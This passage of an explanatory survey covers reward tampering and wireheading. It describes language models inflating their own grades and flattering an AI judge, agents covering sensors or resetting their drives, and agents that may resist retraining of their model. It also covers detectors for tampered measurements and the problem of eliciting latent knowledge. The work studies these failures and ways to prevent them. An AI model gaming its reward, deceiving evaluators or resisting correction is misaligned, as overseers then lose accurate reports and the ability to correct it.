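Africa and Ting tested the lemma's prediction on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Training ran for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples. It made an output more likely when its reward exceeded the recent average.

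The researchers compared three ways of setting the reward. In the control condition, the model only answered and was rewarded for accuracy. In the "honest" condition, it also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward, so the model could earn the maximum by giving itself full marks for any answer.

Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 for summaries in the selfgrade condition. The incentive doesn't explain all of this, because the models also overrated their summaries by about 0.55 in the honest condition, where high grades earned nothing. The difference of about 0.37 is better evidence for the effect of controlling the reward, since both conditions used the same prompts. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 with self-grading and around zero or below without it.

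Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate their grades more on ambiguous tasks because honest work offers a less certain reward. A simpler possible explanation is that grades cannot go above 1. A model with an accuracy of 0.80 can therefore inflate its grades by at most 0.20, while one with an accuracy of 0.05 can inflate them by up to 0.95. The grades for film reviews might have been just as close to the maximum, despite the low inflation figure.

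In the selfgrade condition, Mistral-7B inflated its grades for arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right, probably because it could already do the arithmetic and the reward gave it little incentive to change its answers. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat accuracy and self-grading as separate sources of reward, but this seems less likely because accuracy earned no reward in this condition.

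The experiment makes tampering very easy, since the model only has to write a high number. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a less direct case, in which a language model was trained to simulate the environments where AI agents work. A second model, the judge, scored the accuracy of its simulated observations. The first model learned to insert praise for its own output, such as a remark that an operation had "completed successfully", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both changes raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate. As one remedy, the developers based part of the reward on a rule-based check that the judge's biases could not affect.

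A reward can go wrong in a similar way without any explicit grade. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested rewards computed from a language model's own outputs, such as its confidence or the agreement among several of its answers. Rewarding the probability of an answer led the model to write overly short ones, because multiplying fewer word probabilities gives a higher product. Rewarding low average uncertainty led it to repeat itself. Other rewards degraded more slowly, but adjusting the training settings did not prevent eventual collapse.

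### Dirt under a rug

An agent that grades itself controls its reward directly. In a more ordinary case, an agent has to act on the world to make a sensor give a false reading. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a simulated room of 25 squares, with dirt on four of them and a bin on another. A cleaning robot could vacuum up one piece of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug.

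The robot's reward came from a cheap sensor that counted the squares that did not look dirty, up to a maximum of 24. Osei also recorded the true reward, the number of pieces that reached the bin, but did not use it for training.

Covering dirt is input tampering, because it makes the sensor report a dirty square as clean. The robot could also raise its score by picking up a piece of dirt and never delivering it. The sensor is accurate in that case, since the square is clean, but the designer rewarded the wrong thing.

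Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt and scored 24.0 on the sensor, with a true reward of 0. The other delivered dirt to the bin and scored 23.9, with a true reward of 3.6. The sensor scores were almost the same, but covering takes a single action and delivery requires a trip to the bin, so a learner that discounts later rewards does better by covering.

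A standard learning algorithm, trained on a single layout for 500 episodes, ended with a sensor score of 23 and a true reward of 0. The robot covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. A score of 23 means that three of the four dirty squares no longer looked dirty. Osei's tally includes only two, so the robot had probably picked up a third piece and kept it.

Osei then added a penalty of 2 each time the robot covered dirt, and another penalty of 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end of an episode. Each piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's count has either gone to the bin or triggered one of these penalties. The increase in the sensor's score is therefore equal to the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised acts. Subtracting 2 for each penalised act leaves

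deliveries + penalised acts − 2 × penalised acts = deliveries − penalised acts

Apart from discounting and some extra guidance that Osei gave the robot during training, the corrected reward favours delivery and discourages both shortcuts.

The retrained robot again scored 23 on the sensor, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. The figures still show one penalised act, so the robot must have ended the episode with an undelivered piece of dirt, although Osei describes its final policy as free of both shortcuts.

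Besides penalising the robot for covering dirt, Osei trained it for 800 episodes instead of 500 and took half of every training batch from demonstrations of actual cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true reward fell back towards the original level even though covering dirt was still penalised. The penalty removed the incentive to cover dirt, but the robot also needed examples to learn the longer route to the bin.

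This remedy required Osei to know both shortcuts in advance and to have some way other than the sensor to detect when the robot used them. A designer with that information can correct the reward, but the sensor alone cannot distinguish the retrained robot's score of 23 from the original one.

### An agent that failed at a task worth solving

The robot that covered dirt earned its reward efficiently, but an agent can also tamper and end up with much less reward than it could have had. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a simulated room. They earned a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, with more for getting there sooner. They also received a reward based on three artificial needs, following the theory that reward is relief of the body's needs.

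The agent's three needs were to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time until the agent satisfied it. The sum of the squared needs was the agent's drive, D, and the agent's reward at each step was the fall in D. In some runs, Metoyer changed an otherwise useless action so that it set all three needs to zero. Taking that action is input tampering, because the reward function takes the needs as its input.

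The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, adding the reset action cut successful runs from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20.

The reward gave the agents no reason to abandon the task. Adding up the rewards from the needs over an episode of T steps gives

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Every term in the middle cancels. The starting drive D₀ is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the final drive D_T cannot be negative, so the total cannot exceed 0.75 however often the agent resets its needs. Discounting does not raise this limit, so an agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75 in total.

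Metoyer then compared this limit with what agents could have earned by solving the task. On each of 200 layouts of the first task, a route that used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal was worth at least 1.46 after discounting. The trained agents typically earned around 0.7. The best policy would tamper a little and also solve the task. In a smaller version of the room, a perfect planner gained only 0.012 to 0.048 from having the reset.

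The agents acted almost at random, which does not fit well with the idea that they became addicted to the reset. A random agent would choose the reset on about 14% of steps, and the typical rate in Metoyer's four settings ranged from 6% to 27%. Few of the agents gave up a skill they had acquired. Of the 77 runs in which an agent reached the goal at least once and later failed, only 7 showed signs of having partly learned the task first.

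Metoyer suggests that a nearly random agent with a reset action already collects most of the 0.75 because it often resets its needs by accident. These frequent rewards may mask the rare reward for reaching the goal, especially because the learning algorithm rescales its learning signals within each batch. Metoyer did not test this explanation. Turning the rescaling off did not help, but without it agents failed even when the goal was their only reward, so that comparison is not very informative.

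An incentive to tamper depends on which policy earns the most reward, so even an agent that learned perfectly would have it. Metoyer's agents had only a small incentive to use the reset and none to neglect the task. They failed because the learning algorithm did not find the better policy. The delusion box, Africa and Ting's lemma, and the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues all concern incentives, so none of them would have predicted this failure. An analysis of incentives can also overstate the danger if the learner never discovers a shortcut that would earn more reward.

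Penalising use of the reset led agents to solve the task again. They succeeded in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01 per use, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1, although at 0.1 they learned more slowly than agents without a reset. Metoyer had predicted only 3 successes at 0.1. A small penalty was enough because solving the task was already worth more than failing at it. The tank agent would need a penalty of more than 0.46 because tampering really is the better choice for it.

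The results come from one learning algorithm with almost the same settings throughout. Metoyer also calculated the best routes for an agent that could see the whole room, but the trained agents saw only a small area in front of them.

A follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), tested whether an automated search for useful rewards would find one that resisted the problem. The search tried 240 ways of rewarding agents for new views and for handling objects, and favoured those that helped agents learn two tasks. None of these training runs included a reset action. When Metoyer added one and retrained agents on the first task with the selected reward, their average success rate over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14, which was lower than that of agents given no extra reward.

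## How valuing inferred states removes the incentive

The penalties Osei and Metoyer added made tampering less rewarding, but their agents' reward still came from signals the agents could falsify. Hibbard's proposal in *Model-based Utility Functions* changes how the agent scores its plans and leaves the sensors as they are. The tank agent would treat a reading of "full" as evidence about the water and would not value the reading itself.

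### From a history to a model, and from the model to a utility

The agent first looks for the model that best explains its history h of actions and observations. Models are programs, and the agent picks the program q with the highest value of

P(h | q) × φ(q)

where P(h | q) is the probability that q would have produced those observations in response to those actions, and φ(q) is a prior that favours short programs. The program has internal variables, and some of them may stand for facts that the agent never senses directly.

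In the second step, the agent computes utility from those variables. Its history usually leaves their values uncertain, so it averages over every sequence z of internal states that could have produced the history:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) U(z)

U(z) is the utility of one such sequence. In the tank example, U is 1 if the model's tank contains water and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum is the probability that the tank contains water.

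Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the idea with his dogs. He cannot see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and considers them reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs as his mental model represents them, and he keeps that model accurate by looking and listening.

A designer cannot refer to the variables in an agent's model before the agent has learned them. Hibbard therefore writes the utility function as a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", and the agent has to find the part of its model that matches. If no part matches, or several do, the utility function fails.

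### Guessing a hidden switch

One of Hibbard's two examples has three switches, s, r and v. At each step, r copies the previous value of s, v copies the previous value of r, and s turns on if exactly one of r and v was on. One time in a hundred, s does the opposite. The agent sees s and v but never r, and it scores 1 at each step if it guesses r correctly. It can turn on a delusion box, which replaces both observations with values the agent chooses.

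Once the agent has learned these rules in a training period, Hibbard expects it to guess r correctly 99% of the time with the box off. (His rules would allow a perfect score, because r copies the value of s that the agent saw one step earlier, but this does not affect the comparison.) With the box on, the agent misses the random changes to s. As these accumulate, it loses track of r and ends up guessing correctly only half the time, so it leaves the box off.

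This agent gains nothing from the box, because writing a false observation does not change r. Using the box also hides evidence that the agent needs for its guesses, and Hibbard's general argument relies mainly on this loss of evidence. He accepts that in a world without randomness, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything, so it would neither gain nor lose by using the box.

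Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model of these switches will not use the box. He argues informally that the agent will almost certainly learn that model, and supports this with a computer search through alternative rules. He extrapolates from the two examples to the broader conclusion that agents with model-based utility functions do not delude themselves. Everitt and colleagues also note, in their analysis of reward tampering, that Hibbard demonstrates the idea only in specific cases.

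Later work has given such utilities a firmer mathematical basis. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) appears to be the first rigorous treatment of a general class of utility functions for agents like AIXI. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* covers agents that never perceive their reward but can estimate it at any moment by an experiment, though the experiment may require some sacrifice. The paper derives a bound on regret, the amount such an agent loses by having to learn. Neither paper proves that agents won't tamper with their sensors.

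### The tank with a utility for water

In both of Hibbard's examples, the agent's actions do not affect the switches. The tank agent, by contrast, can change the state it values. Suppose again that the agent knows the tank is empty, but its utility is now 1 if the tank is full and 0 if it is empty.

| Action | Expected total, reward from the reading | Expected total, utility from the water |
|---|---|---|
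| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0 |
| Pump | 0.54 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60 |
| Tape | 0.95 | 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 |
| Pump and tape | 0.75 | 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 |

The agent's forecasts are the same as before, but it now loses by taping, because a taped gauge leaves the tank empty.

A belief-based reward, which pays the agent its probability that the tank is full, ranks the actions in the same way. Let p be that probability before the agent looks at a taped gauge. The gauge reads "full" with certainty whether or not there is water, so Bayes' rule gives

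(1 × p) ÷ (1 × p + 1 × (1 − p)) = p

and the reading changes nothing. After pumping, an honest gauge reads "full" with probability 0.74, which raises the belief to 0.97, and "empty" with probability 0.26, which lowers it to 0.31. These average to 0.8, the probability that the pump worked. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule can expect a reading to make it more certain, but it cannot expect a reading to move its belief in a direction of its choice. To raise the belief that it expects to have, it has to fill the tank. All of this assumes that its model is right about what the tape does.

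The agent also has a reason to keep the gauge working. Suppose it starts from even odds and must decide whether to pump. Without a reading, its best choice is to pump, which gives a full tank with probability 0.9 and is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 after the deduction for pumping. With a reading, it can skip pumping when the gauge reads "full", which is worth 0.9. When the gauge reads "empty", it pumps, which is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.62. The two readings are equally likely, so the average is 0.76. The reading therefore adds 0.76 − 0.7 = 0.06, and an agent that taped over the gauge would lose this as well as the 0.05 penalty.

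### A utility that includes the sensor

A sensor is part of the world, so a utility function over world states could depend on the sensor's state. An appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* therefore separates the sensor's state from the rest of the world state. If utility depends only on the rest, the sensor's state drops out of the expected utility when the agent averages over outcomes, so the agent cannot gain utility from a false signal in itself. The three-line proof covers an agent that acts once.

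The same appendix gives a counterexample for utilities that do not meet this condition. A designer could define the utility of a state as whatever reward the sensor reports in it. This utility is formally a function of the state, but an agent that maximises it will force the sensor to report 1. Hibbard replied that his utility functions differ in spirit from those in the theorem, though the appendix suggests a similar argument applies to both.

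If an agent's utility depends only slightly on the sensor reading, its incentive to tamper is also small. Suppose the tank agent's utility is the water level plus a bonus w when the gauge reads "full". If the agent tapes the gauge as well as pumping, the chance of that reading rises from 0.74 to 1, which adds 0.26w to its expected utility, but the taping itself subtracts 0.05. The agent therefore adds the tape only if w is more than about 0.19, and even then it fills the tank.

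### Following the arrows

Everitt and colleagues wanted results that did not depend on one worked example, so they used *causal influence diagrams*. In these diagrams, squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards or utilities, and circles everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing may affect another, while dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

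An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. For the tank agent that is rewarded for the reading, the path is

action → gauge → reading → reward

For the agent that values the water, it is

action → water → utility

In this second case, the gauge still affects the reading, but the reading affects only the agent's next decision. When an observation affects utility only through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative. The agent might therefore clean the gauge, but it would not tape over it.

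*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves the path rule for problems with a single decision. If there is no path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers in the problem. A path shows only that at least one problem with the same diagram has an incentive. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it cannot establish that one exists or how strong it would be. The tampering diagrams contain several decisions, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. The arguments about tampering mostly need only the simpler half of the rule, that an action cannot affect reward through something it has no path to.

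*Agent Incentives* also gives an example outside robotics. A program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks may gain by changing users' opinions. For instance, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions, because emotional users are easier to predict. The proposed remedy is to reward the program for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't affect the reward.

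An agent may still disturb something it has no incentive to control. The tank agent, for example, could knock the gauge off the wall on its way to the pump. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also distinguishes an incentive, which depends on whether the best policies would benefit from controlling something, from an intention, which depends on the agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

### Fake diamonds on the lens

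Everitt and colleagues apply this analysis to a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds. Its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area.

One square in the grid adds a fake diamond to the agent's view each time the agent visits it, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. Adding a fifth fake clears them all. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then going to look at the goal area.

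A standard agent may have a reason to tamper with its inputs because its reward depends on its current observation. The diagram shows that this incentive is possible, and the grid is a case where it occurs.

A *history-based reward* depends on everything the agent has done and observed. Everitt and colleagues show that some history-based reward avoids input tampering whenever a fixed policy can reliably do the task. Their proof uses a reward that the agent gets only while its history matches that policy. In the grid, the agent gets the reward only if it steps up, steps right and then stops. A designer who knew those steps could program them directly, so the result shows that a suitable reward exists but doesn't help anyone find a useful one.

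A belief-based reward is more practical than a history-based one, because the agent's belief state already summarises the parts of its history that matter for prediction. The belief state contains no information that the history lacks, so a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based reward can. In the grid, the agent's view starts clear, and the agent can clear it again later. Keeping track of where the real diamonds are therefore helps a model predict future views, even while fake ones cover the lens. A reward based on those beliefs can count only the real diamonds.

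The diagram alone does not prove that this works, because arrows still lead from the agent's action to the camera, the observation, the belief and finally the reward. An accurate model protects the reward by discounting faked observations, as in the calculation with the taped gauge. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only on the condition that the reward function can determine from the agent's beliefs whether the agent has done the task.

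Having beliefs about the world does not remove an agent's incentive to wirehead if its reward does not depend on those beliefs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes an agent that plans perfectly over belief states and can rewire its reward. If the rewired reward is higher than any genuine one, the agent's best choice is to rewire, whatever it believes about the world.

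### Why the agent may protect its model

Once reward depends on beliefs, the predictive model that produces those beliefs becomes a possible target for tampering. Suppose the tank agent's model stores its beliefs as two numbers, and the reward function treats the first as the probability that the tank is full. A 90% belief in "full" is then (0.9, 0.1). Tonight an engineer will retrain the model, and the new version will happen to store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The reward function will still treat the first number as the probability of "full", so from tomorrow it will reward the agent for believing that the tank is empty, and the agent will drain the tank.

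Everitt and colleagues call an agent *TI-considering* (TI stands for time inconsistency) if its planning takes into account changes in what it pursues from one time to the next. Today's agent foresees that tomorrow's will drain the tank. Today's model scores that outcome 0 and a full tank 1, so the agent would accept any penalty below 1 to stop the retraining. It could also let the retraining go ahead and change the reward function to match. Unless it finds a way to do that, it may resist retraining even when the new model would be more accurate.

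Hibbard describes a related problem in his own design. As an agent learns more, it should update both its model and the utility function computed from that model. But the agent may calculate that it can get more of what it currently values by removing the updates. His initial remedy divides the work between two agents, one that learns a model without acting and another that acts.

A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its present model will choose all its future actions. It forecasts a full tank tomorrow whether or not the engineer retrains the model, so it has nothing to gain by interfering. Everitt and colleagues conclude that such an agent has no reason to influence its future predictive model, provided it also assumes that its later decisions will not use future models as evidence about the world. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter,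 2018) had already distinguished two kinds of forecast: what will happen if the agent adopts a policy now and something later alters it, and what would happen if the agent followed that policy forever.

A TI-ignoring agent is easier to correct, but it will not protect its model from accidents. In the example, it lets the engineer proceed and then drains the tank, unless someone also updates the reward function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes a similar weakness in earlier results on agents that can modify themselves, where an agent that ignored the possibility of self-modification ran a risk because it was indifferent to it. The better design depends on whether accidental damage or resistance to correction is the bigger danger.

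### The conditions

The claims about both designs assume that the predictive model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose instead that the owner refills the tank whenever the agent's stored probability of "full" is low. The agent could then get a full tank by altering its model to lower that probability, so it would have a reason to tamper with its own beliefs.

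The claims also assume a fixed reward function. An agent rewarded according to its beliefs could still replace the function that computes the reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine belief-based rewards with a rule that the agent judges future outcomes by its current reward function. Under their assumptions, a TI-ignoring agent with both features has no reason to tamper with the reward function or its inputs.

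The reward function must also read the beliefs correctly. This is easy when a belief consists of two labelled numbers. In a neural network, the designers may not know which of thousands of numbers represent the water, and an agent could earn reward by entering a state that the function misreads. A TI-ignoring agent at least keeps the relationship between world and beliefs stable, so someone could in principle learn to read them.

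Designers can sometimes avoid reading the agent's beliefs. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes training in a simulator that can compute the exact belief the evidence supports. One part of the reward checks the agent's action against that belief and ignores the belief the agent writes down. In one example, answering before there was enough evidence scored −7.42, while taking one unnecessary step only slightly discounted the reward. Nobody has such a simulator for most real-world tasks, so the method can't be used for them.

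Finally, the agent's beliefs have to contain the relevant fact. If nothing the agent could ever observe depended on the water, training a model to predict observations would not push it to represent the water. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tested a version of this with a simple machine that moves among a fixed set of hidden states. A network trained to predict the machine's output came to represent the machine's state only as the output became more informative, even though the full history of outputs always determined the state.

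### Reward as evidence of what the owner wants

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* proposes that the agent learn a utility function over states from rewards, so that designers don't have to write one by hand. The agent treats each reward as evidence about what its owner values, much as the mice in the two-step task treated water as evidence about the ports.

The agent starts with a set of possible utility functions and a probability for each. After receiving reward r in state s, it keeps only the functions that assign r to s. It then rates each action by the utility it expects to assign to the outcome once it has seen the reward.

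Without a further restriction, this agent behaves exactly like an ordinary reinforcement learner. Every utility function consistent with a reward of r gives the state a utility of r, so the expected utility always equals the reward. The agent can therefore raise its expected utility by falsifying the reward, because it will treat the false reward as evidence that the outcome was good.

In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 in either case. If the agent loses and forces its reward sensor to read 1, it will conclude that losing is worth 1. This plan has an expected utility of 1, so the agent prefers it to the neutral position.

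The remedy is to allow only *consistency-preserving* actions. An action is consistency-preserving if, in every state it might lead to, the agent's predicted probability of each reward matches the probability implied by its current beliefs about the utility function. If the agent plans to force the sensor, it predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about the utility function give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the constraint rules out the plan. Losing without forcing the sensor has an expected value of (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

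Everitt and Hutter prove that under this constraint the agent rates each outcome by its current beliefs about the utility function, so it cannot gain by planning to change those beliefs. It still learns from the rewards it receives. The designer does not have to list the actions that count as wireheading, but the agent's two sets of predictions must agree whenever the sensor is working properly. Some false signals also satisfy the constraint. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 would pass in the neutral position, because the agent expects a reward of 0 there. Everitt and Hutter assume that the agent will not falsify its sensor without a reason.

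They also tested the idea in a simulation with 20 states, ten possible utility functions and rewards from −3 to 3. The ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the sensor falsely reported 3. The constrained agent based its initial probabilities for the utility functions on two states where the researchers knew the sensor was accurate. Under most settings, the constraint then allowed it to choose only states with accurate sensor readings.

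The proof and the simulation both cover an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Hibbard warns that an agent maximising utility under a constraint will choose actions that remove the constraint. That danger cannot arise with a single action, because the agent has no later choices to free from the constraint.

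## Where valuing inferred states still fails

An agent that values the water will leave the gauge alone only if its model represents the water. Designers usually train such models to predict observations, and a model can do that well without representing the water.

### When "full" means the reading

Suppose nobody tapes over the gauge during training. The model learns that "full" readings tend to follow other "full" readings and that pumping makes them more likely. It needs only one internal variable to predict all of this. The designers may label that variable "tank full", but it could equally mean "the gauge tends to read full", because the two always go together in the training data.

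Once the agent tapes over the gauge, the reading no longer tracks what the gauge is meant to measure. If the model's variable follows the reading, the model predicts that taping is certain to switch the variable on. Taping then scores 0.95 again, compared with at most 0.6 for pumping, so the agent chooses taping.

The designers could show the model tape that sometimes peels off. As in the grid with fake diamonds, the model would then predict better if it tracked what was behind the false picture. But realistic predictions don't guarantee a representation useful for planning. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) warns that an internal state that mainly supports generating images can fail when used for planning.

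### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if the model represents both the water and the reading, the designers still have to find the part that represents the water. This is a case of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of training an AI system to report what it believes about facts that people cannot observe. Paul Christiano and colleagues posed the problem in 2021.

Suppose the designers train a small network to read the tank agent's internal activity and output the probability that the tank is full. They check its answers on tanks with uncovered gauges. A network that reports the agent's belief about the water would do well, but so would one that predicts what a person looking at the gauge would conclude. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) uses the established names "direct translator" for the first and "human simulator" for the second. If the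 designers base the agent's reward on a human simulator, taping is worth 0.95 again.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training method that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, an honest agent and one that predicts the evaluator's verdict give the same answers, so the training does not favor the honest one. Their answers may differ later, when the evaluator is wrong.

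Their example is an agent that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. The station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the developers check answers against a second station, the agent scores best by ignoring the jammed gauge and estimating the wind from the other measurements. If they check against the same report, the agent gets full marks for answering "no wind". The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so they cannot directly check answers about it.

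The theorem shows only that training can't guarantee an honest agent, so training might still produce one most of the time. Harris and colleagues point to evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, and honest reporting may be simpler than modelling an evaluator's mistakes. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that choose between agents by examining their internal workings. Earlier studies cited by Harris and colleagues found that a language model's internal activity can indicate whether a statement is true even when its written output is misleading.

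Harris and colleagues tested a way to train with an unreliable evaluator. They showed the language model Qwen2.5-7B a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and asked it whether the answer was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. A label in the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers used a label the model had never seen, for an evaluator who was not suggestible at all.

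The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Three of the nine runs failed to improve. The task was easier than the tank problem, because telling the truth already earned the model more reward whenever accepting a wrong answer earned less than 1. An owner who sees only a taped gauge could not reward the truth as reliably.

### Detecting false measurements

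Designers can also look for signs that an apparently good result is false. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four datasets for testing ways to do this (*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, 2023). Each example has several measurements of one outcome, and in some examples all the measurements are positive even though the outcome did not happen.

In one dataset, a short computer program puts a diamond in a vault, and more code tries to steal or protect it. The three measurements are the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one case, all three are positive even though the code has removed the diamond, because it left an equally hard rock and made the vault return the right shine and description.

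The researchers gave each detection method a small set of simple cases in which the measurements were always right, and a larger set in which some were false, without revealing which. One of the more successful methods used disagreement between measurements. For example, if the water tank stood on a scale and the agent taped over the gauge, the scale would still show an empty tank. A detector could learn what the model's internal activity looks like when the agent has interfered with only one instrument, and might then recognise the same activity when it has interfered with both.

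Roger and colleagues scored each method by how often it rated a real success above a false one, so guessing would score 50%. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, although the researchers give conflicting descriptions of how close these came to a detector trained on the true outcomes. On stories about an AI system that had to earn a profit and sometimes deceived its auditor, the detector trained on true outcomes was almost perfect and no other method came close. The relevant information was evidently hard to find there without knowing the outcomes. The simple baselines did better than the new methods at judging whether a piece of code was correct.

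Later results were similarly mixed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors that used the models' internal features to flag cases that differed substantially from the training environment. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They conclude that the technique may be good enough when little is at stake.

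The 2023 tests also used fixed examples that the researchers had written or generated. An agent that lost reward whenever a detector caught it tampering would have a reason to find forms of tampering that the detector misses, and a fixed dataset cannot measure how well the detector would perform against such an agent.

### Gaining by forgetting

A belief-based reward depends on what the agent believes when the reward arrives. If the agent picks the plan that will earn it the most reward, that plan may be to deceive itself.

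Suppose the tank is empty and the agent knows it. The agent could tape over the gauge, then erase its memory of both the tape and the empty tank. It would return to even odds that the tank is full, see "full" on the gauge, and raise its belief to 0.9. If the agent scores this plan by that later belief, the plan gets 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 after the penalty for taping, compared with 0.6 for pumping. The plan gets only −0.05 if the agent uses its present beliefs, because it knows the tank will still be empty.

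An agent that remembers what it did and updates by Bayes' rule cannot gain in this way. Let b be its belief that the tank is full, just before it looks at the gauge. To find the belief it should expect to hold afterwards, take its belief after each possible reading o and weight it by the probability of that reading:

Σₒ Pr(o) × [Pr(o | full) × b ÷ Pr(o)] = b × Σₒ Pr(o | full) = b

The probability of each reading cancels, and the probabilities of all possible readings given a full tank add up to 1. So the expected future belief equals the present one, whether or not the gauge is taped.

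The cancellation fails if the agent forgets the tape. The agent knows today that the gauge will read "full" with probability 1, but after forgetting it will assign that reading a probability of 0.5. Forgetting also raises its belief from 0 to 0.5 before it sees the gauge. An untaped gauge would then lower the belief to (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.18 on average, so the agent still needs the tape to keep its false belief from falling.

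Designers can avoid this by having the agent score each plan by the states its current model predicts. Everitt and colleagues describe agents with belief-based rewards that do this. But the approach works only for an agent that plans. An agent that learns by trial and error is rewarded according to what it believes at the time. If it tapes over the gauge once and forgets that it did, it receives a reward of 0.9 and becomes more likely to do it again. A record of its actions that it cannot erase would help, because the agent could then discount the reading.

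### Pointing to the water in a model that changes

The designers also have to specify which part of the agent's model its utility refers to. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, calls this the *pointers problem*. People value things as they themselves understand them, such as clean water or a friend's happiness, and an agent's model may divide up the world differently. Hibbard proposed writing a description for the agent to match against whatever model it learns. *Model-based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires the designer to make some assumptions about the environment.

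A correct match may also stop working when the agent learns more. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that understands classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a better, quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and no longer knows how to apply its goal. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things assumed to exist in a model.

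An agent whose goal refers only to its observations avoids the crisis, because its possible observations stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this option because designers care about the outside world, and the agent may manipulate a signal that only stands in for that world.

de Blanc proposes instead to translate the new model's states into the old model's states and then apply the old utility. Let φ(s | s′) be the probability that the new state s′ corresponds to the old state s. The utility of the new state is

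U_new(s′) = Σₛ φ(s | s′) U_old(s)

A computer searches for φ and a translation in the other direction that together make the two models agree best on what the agent will observe and how its actions change the state.

De Blanc tried this with an agent that believes it is in a four-cell corridor and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten searches matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle cell about equally between the old middle two. The translated utility was 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as hoped.

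De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it takes too much computation for large models. It could also bring back the problem with the tape. Suppose the tank agent's old model has only the states "full" and "empty", and its new model adds "empty with a taped gauge". The new state always produces a "full" reading. In the old model, a full tank produces that reading 90% of the time and an empty one 10%. On de Blanc's measure of mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the new state's readings are therefore closer to those of "full" (0.11) than to those of "empty" (2.30).

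The search also compares how states change, and that comparison might outweigh this difference. If it doesn't, the method will translate "empty with a taped gauge" as "full". The agent's new model would then correctly represent the tank as empty, but the agent would still assign that state the utility of a full tank.

### Plans that exploit errors in the model

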